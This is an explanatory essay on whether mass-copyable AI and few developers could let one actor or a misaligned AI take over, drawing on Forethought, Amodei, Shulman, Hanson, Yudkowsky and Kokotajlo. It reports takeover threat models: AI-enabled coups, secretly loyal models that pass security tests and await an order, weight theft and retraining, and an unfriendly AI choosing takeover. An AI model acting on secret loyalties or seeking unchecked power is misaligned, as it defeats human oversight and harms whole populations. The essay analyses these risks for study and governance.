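# Copyable AI, few developers and the chance of a first-mover takeover

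## The question and the terms it needs

Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and only a few companies train the strongest systems. Researchers disagree about whether these two facts could give one actor power that nobody else can resist. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model that does most of the work of a skilled scientist or engineer, and is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Some researchers think that by the time the rival has an equally good model, the first company, or the model itself, will be too powerful to stop. Others think the company will simply face a competitor with a million copies of its own four months later.

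In a first-mover takeover, whoever first has very capable AI, or that AI itself, seizes lasting, unchecked power over a country or the world. It could take three forms, which differ in who ends up in charge and whom they have to overcome.

The leaders of a company or government might use AI to take control of their own country, which some writers call an AI-enabled coup. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats could have AI systems carry out their orders instead of people, who sometimes refuse. He lists AI companies among the actors to worry about, but ranks them below states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

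A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, might take over for its own ends. Amodei thinks a large enough population of very capable AI copies would have "a fairly good shot" at this if it chose to try. People disagree about whether it would try, and Amodei rejects the view that first principles show this to be inevitable or even probable.

A country or bloc might use AI to dominate all the others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief that this will happen the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect the first actor with superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything, to be able to neutralise its opponents using few resources. They also assume that the operators will keep control of the system. If the operators lost control, the AI itself would take over instead of the country or bloc.

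A foreign rival four months behind in AI may deter conquest abroad yet do nothing to protect citizens whose own government uses AI against them. Amodei similarly argues that several powers could hold each other in check while each represses its own population.

### Having an advantage and using it

The usual standard for power on a world scale is decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's online reading guide, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". What counts as sufficient depends on the time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be far from enough today. The standard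 is also much higher than what seizing a single country requires. An actor that can wreck the world cannot necessarily rule it, since ruling may also require safety from every later attack.

An actor can have such an advantage and never use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, though it might not have succeeded. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept the equivalent bet. For takeovers by people, then, the chance that somebody gains the ability to take over is only an upper limit on the chance that somebody does so.

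### Training, weights and copies

Training is the process that produces a model. The developer feeds in an enormous number of examples, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The few organisations that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

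When training ends, the weights sit in a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing. But each copy, meaning each running instance of the model, needs chips and electricity for as long as it works. Inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, therefore limits how many copies can work at once. Analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents, one of which equals a single Nvidia H100 chip. Running a model can be expensive. Liberty (2026), in the newsletter *Living One Model Ahead*, cites figures published by OpenAI showing that its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

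The million copies in the example would run on the chips that trained the model. Amodei expects the computing clusters of about 2027 to be large enough to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as many hours of work as ten million people. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of capability, because useful work may also depend on local information, specialised tools and permissions, and because coordination between copies may be unreliable. All the copies start with the same weights, so they may share weaknesses.

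It also matters who directs the copies. Grace notes that an AI's copies could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. Control of new technologies is usually divided in this way. If a developer rents a million copies to thousands of customers, those copies become a means of takeover only if one actor commands them or if they share a goal of their own.

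Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, whether by publication, imitation, staff moves, sale, distillation or theft. Some developers speed it up deliberately by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be done without the consent of the stronger model's owner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, it helps followers catch up but cannot directly advance the frontier. Theft of the weights can give followers more than distillation does, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) warns that a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. However, a thief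 with few chips could run only a few copies of the model.

A leader can also slow diffusion by hoarding, which means keeping its own innovations secret while using those that others publish.

### The two arguments

The argument that a takeover could happen has four premises.

1. Only a few developers can train the most capable models.
2. Copying brings large gains, because one trained model can supply the labour of a huge workforce.
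3. The leader's advantage over the next developer grows, or at least holds.
4. The leader can convert that advantage into power that others cannot resist.

The third premise is where AI is supposed to differ from earlier technologies. Amadori and colleagues reason that once AI systems do most AI research, the quality of a developer's AI will determine how fast the developer can improve it. The developer with the best AI will then progress fastest, and its lead will grow. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so fast that each advance speeds up the next.

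Bostrom's version, as Grace summarizes it, requires weaker assumptions. The follower can be on the same path as the leader, only a little later. If progress along that path accelerates steeply enough, the follower will still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Amadori and colleagues list the means that supporters of the fourth premise have in mind, including new weapons of mass destruction, drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Amodei is not confident that deterrence would hold, because AI might locate nuclear submarines or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. It might also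 win a country over through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

The opposing argument has three premises.

1. Rivals are close behind the leader.
2. The leader's secrets do not keep.
3. Others are able and willing to resist.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of it in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. A small group with better technology does further research more slowly than everyone else together, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its small size. It usually does better by selling or leasing its technology. Anyone who expects AI to break this pattern therefore has to explain what makes AI unusual.

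The premise that rivals are close has decent support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, puts advanced open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones.

The premise about secrets is less certain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) holds that with current cybersecurity developers cannot prevent a state from stealing their models. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development* (2026) finds that part of the gain in efficiency is specific to individual developers, so diffusion may be slower than people often assume. The same study attributes advances at the frontier mainly to larger amounts of training compute. If that is right, a leaked method will not be enough for a rival who cannot buy the chips to reach the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheaper systems catch up with the frontier,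 acknowledges that proprietary innovations could slow the process substantially. It still predicts that followers will catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some progress, but that would do little to prevent a takeover that needs only months.

A rival can resist before it has caught up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can sabotage a threatening AI project with relative ease, by covert cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by striking its data centres. They would have to know about the project first. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects leading companies to increasingly keep their best models to themselves, because the work of releasing a model slows down building the next one. A rival who sees only the released models will underestimate how far ahead the leading companies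 are.

The two arguments have more in common than their conclusions suggest. A field with few developers can still have close rivals. Copying doesn't in itself favour the leader, since the company four months behind can copy its own model too. It widens the gap between those who have both a strong model and many chips and those who lack either. For two developers with similar numbers of chips, the remaining dispute is whether the better model stays better and whether being better is enough to win.

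### Three quantities

Settling the example requires knowing how long the lead is, how much capability is gained per month, and how large a capability gap a takeover would require. A lead here means calendar time unless another unit is given. Multiplying the lead by the monthly gain gives a rough size for the gap, which can then be compared with the gap required.

The second quantity can change quickly. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster and the rival still trails by four months. The gap between the two companies then equals forty months of progress at the old pace. Patel's essay makes this point about the gap between companies' released and unreleased models, where the same number of months means a larger difference in capability as progress speeds up. But the rival may speed up too. If it stays the same amount of progress behind, it will trail by only about twelve days. Much of the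 disagreement about whether a lead lasts is over whether the gap stays fixed in months or in progress.

Measurements of computing power and catch-up times are the most direct evidence on the size of the lead, though they mostly cover models that the public can see. Recent cases show how long particular leads and secrets lasted. Evidence on the value of a month comes from experiments on what additional copies contribute, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and reports from inside the companies. Liberty quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying in September 2026 that having the Astra model before its general release let the company move some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's account of some product plans, but it suggests that early access can be quite valuable. Economic models can show which assumptions make a lead grow or shrink,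 but not which assumptions are true. Forecasts and surveys record what informed people expect.

The decisive gap is the hardest of the three to define. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as open research questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like, what level of intelligence it needs, and whether destroying an opponent's nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against a country with today's systems but give no such advantage over a competitor only slightly behind.

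In 2014 Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spends a hundred billion dollars a year would need a hundredfold increase, so the growth of AI budgets has by itself made the required jump much smaller. One commenter on Grace's guide objected that the original figure was too high, because an actor would not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than those armies, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war. History includes cases where small forces with better technology defeated large ones, and cases where the holders of a technological monopoly conquered nobody, but none where the technology could copy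 itself or do the research for its successor.

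## Arguments about what copying does to power

Copying changes what anyone with a strong model can do, although rivals can copy their models too. The owner pays to develop a skill once and can then run many copies that have it, and whatever one copy learns can pass to the rest. Copies also share dispositions, so a huge workforce of them might act as one agent or obey one person. It could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers who now limit rulers by refusing to cooperate.

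### A skill paid for once

A country that wants twice as many good engineers has to educate each of them, and training an expert can take decades. An AI developer pays to train a model once, and every copy has the skill from the start. An owner can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, imagines a company giving its AI workers the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field, because it can spread the cost over thousands of copies. The company could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and assign them to a thousand projects at once. The essay's author is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

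In *Train once, deploy many*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) try to estimate how much copying is worth. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running copy needs a few dozen. Let T be the computing power (compute) used for training and I the compute used to run copies. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that twice as many copies do twice as much work, and that each tenfold cut in training compute can be offset by using 10^c times as much compute to run copies. Output is then proportional to I × T^c. Their earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

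If c is 1, a developer that doubles its chips and uses them both to train and to run its model gets four times the output, because the better model does twice as much per chip and runs on twice as many chips. A developer with half the leader's chips therefore produces only a quarter as much.

The formula has limits. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the tradeoff between training and running to hold over a few factors of ten, and for any given task, more training probably stops bringing meaningful improvement at some point. They set aside prices, which would probably fall as AI output grew. The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work is also doubtful for jobs that don't split into separate pieces.

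Chips are the more immediate constraint. Someone with a brilliant model and a hundred chips could run perhaps three copies of it, by Epoch AI's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page for November 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. The constraint would loosen if AI took over chip production. Erdil and Besiroglu model a toy economy in which AI makes the chips and reinvests all its output. They assume that chips are the only capital and never wear out, and find that each doubling of the chip stock raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating.

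### What one copy learns

Human organisations waste much of what their members learn. A chief executive sees filtered reports, and each new employee needs years to absorb what earlier employees knew. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and collects what they learn. The copies would pass this back as written summaries, internal representations that models exchange directly, or edits to the weights. The essay cites Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers, as an existing example. If this kind of shared learning worked in general, a firm with more copies would also learn faster, and its advantage would grow with use.

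Combining what different copies learn may not work in general. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post about software copies of human minds, the economist Robin Hanson argued that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that keeps all the adaptations. The copy that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than the specialist. An owner therefore has to choose between keeping every copy identical, which sacrifices some skill, and letting them specialise, which weakens the argument that a million copies will behave as one. Where copies do share what they learn, a false belief or a planted instruction picked up by one could also reach them all.

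### Copies that act as one

Large organisations are hard to run partly because their members want different things. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered what would happen if the members all wanted the same thing. The paper is about emulations, hypothetical software that mimics a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. A January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the argument to intelligent software generally.

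Shulman's procedure starts with a saved snapshot of one emulation. The owner puts copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects the software directly, until its loyalties are clear. If it passes, the owner can start any number of copies with the same loyalties. Since experience might change a copy's values, each one works only briefly before the owner deletes it and starts another from the snapshot. Emulations that accept this for the sake of shared aims form what Shulman calls a superorganism. Billions of copies could staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents.

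Such groups might also outcompete ordinary societies. They would be more productive, because the owner could copy a worker at its moment of peak concentration for every short task. They might also be harder to deter with nuclear weapons. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but bring retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would see that as a disaster, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had new hardware.

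Shulman did not think the result had to be tyranny, since uniform officials could enforce a liberal constitution just as well. Two states that distrust each other could put copies of their own officials on joint inspection teams. They could regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so that neither side could use what the inspectors saw to plan an attack.

Hanson thinks Shulman overrates shared values, because creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly. In nature and in business, strong loyalty is common in small groups and rare in large ones, which suggests that it is hard to maintain. Most of the gains from coordination could come from property rights, contracts and trade, which such a society would need anyway. Hanson grants that workers doing the same range of tasks would often be copies of one well-trained mind and would cooperate a little better as a result, but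 sees no reason why that should extend to a whole civilisation. This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over an open market, though it is weaker against a ruler who is willing to lose some efficiency to get obedience.

Today's AI models resemble part of Shulman's picture. Every copy of a model starts from the same weights, and an operator can shut it down after a single task. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew a similar conclusion in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects that, without international coordination, one to five companies will each run about a million copies of their one to three smartest models. If those models are superintelligent, he said, "there's basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything, including what armies of robots do and what people read on their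 phones.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that nobody can currently choose the values of those minds, because developers do not know how to give a model exactly the values they intend. If they learn how, the choice falls by default to the companies' chief executives, and possibly to just one of them. He would prefer a vote in which everyone takes part, which would spread power even if there were still only ten AIs.

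The remark treats all the copies of a model as one mind, which is questionable. Copies that serve different customers receive different instructions and build up different memories. Two of them might draft opposing arguments in the same lawsuit. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* distinguishes between developing models, running them and having the power to direct them. A few developers could license their models to many hosting companies, whose many users would give the models their instructions. Ten minds would decide almost everything only if training fixes the goals that matter and instructions just fill in the details. That could be true of misaligned models that share a hidden goal.

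There is good evidence that copies make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten copies of one model into a prediction market. The group was right 67.6% of the time, about the same as a single copy. Across four families of models, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. By the standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters and a million to about 1.5. This limit applies to pooled judgement, and a million copies can still do a great deal of work by writing separate pieces of software. But they will tend to overlook the same bugs, and an attacker who can fool one copy can probably fool the rest.

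Models from different companies seem to differ less than one might hope. In the same experiments, the correlation between different models was 0.40. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the apparent similarity can almost vanish, depending on what the analyst counts as independent behaviour. For example, two models may both fail a question only because it is very hard.

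### Doing without other people

Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, calls these people the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally required, but AI could do their work instead.

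In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could lead to a coup. They assume AI far more capable than today's, better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The three risk factors they identify are singular loyalty, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one leader, and it could result from fairly ordinary decisions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power pushes a country to hastily replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When an illegal order arrives, some of the robots carry it out. A coup would not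 require automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. In a civilian government, loyal AI officials would let a leader watch the population and enforce the law selectively against opponents, removing checks on the leader's power one at a time.

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely to create one. In one scenario, a chief executive replaces the research staff with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, which eventually design systems for the army. The army's systems pass their security tests and wait for the order to act. Copying makes this much worse than planting a human spy, because an entire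 workforce could descend from a few compromised models.

Researchers have built simple models that hide their goals. But Forethought acknowledges that it would currently be very difficult to train a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, since this takes a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. Detection methods may also improve. Auditors would still be at a disadvantage if their own AI were much weaker than the company's.

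Exclusive access means that only a few executives or officials can use the most capable AI. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of developers, and automation to replace the employees who would otherwise work with the best models. The few people with access could hack into the army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking over others. They could have AI design new weapons and robots build them, with no human workers to raise the alarm. Or they could use AI for strategy, propaganda and legal manoeuvres in a conventional coup. More than 200 such coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Exclusive access also makes the other two factors more likely, because it helps an executive hide a secret loyalty and a president get loyal systems into the army.

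One of these routes, secretly building a private army, requires factories and robots that run without people, which copying software does not provide. A campaign of clever political advice and selective prosecution could begin with much less, but it would leave in place many of the people who can still refuse to cooperate. Forethought thinks the risk would be serious even with several equally capable companies, and significantly higher with a single dominant project.

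Copies could also stop a coup by refusing to help with it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. An article about the proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recommends that AI agents working for the government refuse to violate a core set of prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which O'Keefe described on a Lawfare podcast as perfectly loyal and willing to break the law. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks.

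When soldiers are ordered to fire on protesters, some obey and others refuse, so a plotter has to guess how many will obey. Copies of one AI model would probably nearly all respond the same way. If their training to refuse such orders worked, a would-be dictator would have nobody in the army to bribe or frighten. If it failed for a particular kind of order, it would probably fail throughout the army.

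Forethought describes several ways that training AI to follow the law could fail to prevent a coup. In a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal, and a leader with AI advisers could construct a persuasive justification for their actions. Some steps towards a coup, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be against the law. A senior insider with access to the weights might also train a version of the model that breaks its original rules and obeys the insider. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that current training methods often fail to make models follow their developers' written rules even when everyone involved wants them to.

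For these reasons Forethought wants security that holds against a company's own executives, outside audits for secret loyalties, and several independent suppliers of military AI. If one supplier had corrupted its systems, the other suppliers' systems could resist. That protection is weak if all the suppliers design their products with the same company's AI. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that similar agents may oversee each other poorly, and that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a system is. Still, similar training data and methods may explain why different companies' models make the same unintended mistakes, whereas a secret loyalty is added by one company. A second supplier could therefore help against the loyalty even if it did little about the mistakes.

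### Copies for the rival

These arguments assume that the owner keeps the model to itself. A company that stole a competitor's weights would gain as many expert workers as its chips could run, perhaps overnight, whereas hiring away the competitor's best engineer adds only one. Shulman expected unprecedented incentives for piracy, because labour would be a far larger share of business costs than any software is today. *What fully automated firms will look like* concludes that once anyone can copy labour, a firm's intellectual property becomes its main protection against competitors.

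Theft by a state looks feasible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies say "we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already" and see their job as making theft difficult and annoying. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that 80,000 Hours summarises, Chinese agents steal the leading American company's model in February 2027 and run several copies on their own servers. But the American company has thousands of copies at work and a better model by March, and China is still two months behind later that year.

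The formula from Erdil and Besiroglu gives a rough estimate of what a rival gains by stealing the leader's model. Suppose the rival has a quarter of the leader's chips, both split their chips between training and running models in the same proportions, and c is 1. The rival produces a sixteenth of the leader's output with its own model and a quarter with the stolen one, because it then has the full benefit of the leader's training and lacks only the chips to run as many copies. If the two had equal numbers of chips, their output would already have been equal under this formula, so theft helps most against a leader with more chips or better methods.

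Followers can also catch up without breaking into the leader's systems, by running open-weight models or by distilling the leader's model, which they can do as long as the leader sells access to it.

Stolen copies of a model keep the dispositions it was trained to have. Anthropic wants Claude to treat anyone who has stolen its weights as having no legitimate authority over it, so stolen copies might not cooperate with the thief. They might even be secretly loyal to their former owner. But a thief with the weights can retrain the model, and a capable government presumably would.

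A leak to a foreign government does little to prevent a coup at home. According to Forethought, the risk of a coup is greatest when a single actor controls a dangerous capability, but the risk from terrorists and hostile states grows as more people get it. Forethought recommends sharing the most dangerous capabilities, under monitoring, with auditors, legislators and several government bodies, but not with the public.

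Whether copying does more for the leader or for its followers depends mainly on how secure the weights are and who owns the chips.

| | Leader owns most of the chips | Rivals own about as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay secret | The leader has the better model and far more copies | Rivals can run as many copies, but of their own models |
| Weights leak | Rivals have the same model but far fewer copies | Rivals match the leader until it trains a better model |

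Secrecy can end in a day, while a rival that lacks chips needs time to buy or make them when they are already scarce. A large advantage in chips is therefore more dependable than secrecy in a contest that lasts only months. It is most dependable for a developer that owns its chips, because one that rents them needs the owner's cooperation to keep its copies running.

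## Arguments about whether a lead lasts

A developer with secret methods or more chips than anyone else can take over only if it stays ahead long enough. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether one project could stay ahead that long while the rest of the world also made progress.

### One project against the world

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog they shared. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

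Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

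Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools barely changed the minds that used them. He argued that, until now, the processes that produce new designs have hardly improved themselves. Evolution produced cats without becoming much better at evolving, and scientists make discoveries with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the process that produces new designs. Below some threshold of ability, it would be too weak to find useful changes, but above it each change would speed up the next.

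On that view even a tiny lead could be enough. Yudkowsky imagined a world that already has machines able to build almost anything atom by atom, where one state gets researchers who run as software a day before its rivals. Within an hour the researchers might upgrade themselves to 100,000 times human speed, and the rest of the day would give them about 260 years of thinking time. Hanson saw this as the central issue. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could outgrow the world in less time than the gap between competing teams, because nothing in past growth rates suggested it.

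Hanson compared the idea to business plans that show a slow start followed by explosive growth. Such plans always come with a coherent story, yet very few million-dollar investments return billions. Feedback is also common in ordinary economies. For instance, cheaper transport lets firms specialise more, and some specialise in improving transport. Yudkowsky answered that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do grow explosively, so no general law forbids it. Hanson agreed, but said that being able to model explosive growth is little evidence that it will happen.

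### Whether improvements spread

Everyone might grow together, so fast growth alone would not produce a single winner. In the post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that improvements would stay where they were made. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that none could use what another had learned. Two AIs would store their concepts of an apple in incompatible ways, and learning from raw data would usually be easier for a new program than importing either version. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to pass on. An AI clever enough to translate them would be able to do AI research itself, and by then the intelligence explosion would have started. Even if AIs could trade improvements, nobody could install them in a human brain.

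Hanson did not expect a lone project to keep a lead. In "Shared AI Wins" he argued that new technologies start out in many forms and then converge on a few standards, and that people who stick with odd designs fall behind because they cannot use everyone else's improvements. He also thought an AI would need far more learned content than a lone project could assemble. In "Dreams of Autarky" he described a common bias among futurists toward imagining self-sufficient space colonies, factories and research groups. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but small groups that trade with the world remain far more capable. Developers who feared losing could also buy shares in one another.

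Hanson has turned out to be more right about sharing. Developers have converged on similar designs and build on each other's open-weight models. Distillation passes skills between models with different internals, because the outputs are text that any of them can learn from. He was less right about where the content would come from. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, but today's models learn mostly from huge amounts of fairly raw text. Much of the sharing between developers is also voluntary. A company that publishes its methods could stop doing so, and its rivals would then lose access to new methods that their models could have used.

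In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson worried that the belief that the winner will take everything is self-fulfilling. Developers who hold it stop sharing and devote all their resources to winning, and their rivals have to do the same. He granted that one group might gain enormous wealth from a sudden breakthrough and turn it into an overwhelming military advantage. But he argued that people could tell this story about any big technology and that governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being first, so anyone who thinks AI is different should explain why.

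Yudkowsky replied that the answer depends on how steep the path of technology is. If the path is smooth, nobody can dominate even when everyone keeps secrets. If it is steeper, a developer can pull ahead through compound growth, but only when developers refuse to share. If it has cliffs, one discovery can enable a developer to take over the world, even after years of honest sharing. Beliefs about winning can therefore create a winner only on the steeper path without cliffs. Yudkowsky thought that AI had cliffs. He added that an AI with unfriendly goals might value trading with the world at 10 units and taking it over at 1,000, and would then choose to take over. This example, with its invented numbers, gives the AI a motive for takeover but doesn't explain how it would become capable of one.

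### Many projects close together

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side from Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the economy and provide almost the same military capabilities. The AI that Yudkowsky imagined suddenly appearing in an ordinary world would instead arrive in a world full of systems nearly as good. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though it is slow only by comparison. It means that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

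People who cite Christiano often conclude that no project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. They expect many projects to advance together, trading and stealing technology, and coalitions to form against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagrees without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He accepts Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still puts the chance that a single project or AI will be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

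Kokotajlo thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. A country that had got 30 years ahead of all the others could therefore have taken over. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes between about four months and three years, and he considers leads of that length fairly normal for technology projects.

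In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" at some point and start hoarding, backed by huge investments or government money. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut this to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. This is a slip, because at 10 to 100 times that pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years. The error matters because he needs the equivalent of 30 years for a takeover. On his figures, a six-month lead is enough once progress is 20 times faster, but on the correct figures it has to be 60 times faster. At 10 times, the slow end of his range, the leader would be far short of a takeover.

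### Hoarding in numbers

The most natural objection is that the leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model of hoarding. Each project makes innovations, decides which to publish, and can use its own secrets as well as everything anyone has published. He gives no numbers, but adding a few makes the model easier to follow.

Suppose developer A makes 10 innovations a month, B makes 9, and twenty smaller developers make 5 each, for a total of 119. All the innovations are different and equally useful. If every developer publishes half of its innovations, 59.5 become public each month. A can use those and its own 5 secrets, which makes 64.5, while B can use 64. The table shows what happens when some developers behave differently.

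| | A can use each month | B can use each month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes half | 64.5 | 64 |
| A publishes nothing, and the others still publish half | 64.5 | 59 |
| A publishes nothing, and B and one small developer share only with each other | 57.5 | 61.5 |
| Everyone except A pools all their work and shuts A out | 10 | 109 |

When only A stops publishing, it gets no more innovations than before, but B gets 5 fewer a month. A's monthly advantage over B rises from 0.5 to 5.5, although A makes only about 8% of the world's innovations. A leader can therefore widen its lead without out-innovating the world, but it depends on the world's published work. If everybody stopped publishing, A would have 10 innovations a month to B's 9, and both would progress far more slowly.

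A's lead also depends on its rivals not uniting. B could overtake A by partnering with just one of the twenty small developers. A could then look for a partner too, and the race would be between blocs.

Kokotajlo doubts that coalitions of this kind will form easily, because he thinks AI progress comes mostly from rare, talented people talking face to face. This argument looks weaker now, because most advances at the frontier seem to come from using more training compute, and companies can pool chips by contract. He also points out that a successful coalition is itself a project that might gain a decisive advantage. That is true, but a takeover by a coalition would be a different outcome from a takeover by one company, even if only a few people ran the coalition.

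Keeping its own secrets would be much easier for company A than shutting A out completely would be for everyone else. The others would all have to stop publishing and keep A from learning anything through their products or employees.

A's own secrets may not last either. If none leak, its lead over B grows by 5.5 innovations a month and reaches 66 after a year. But if every secret leaks after six months, B's as well as A's, then A never holds more than 60 secrets at a time and B never more than 27, so the lead stops growing at 33.

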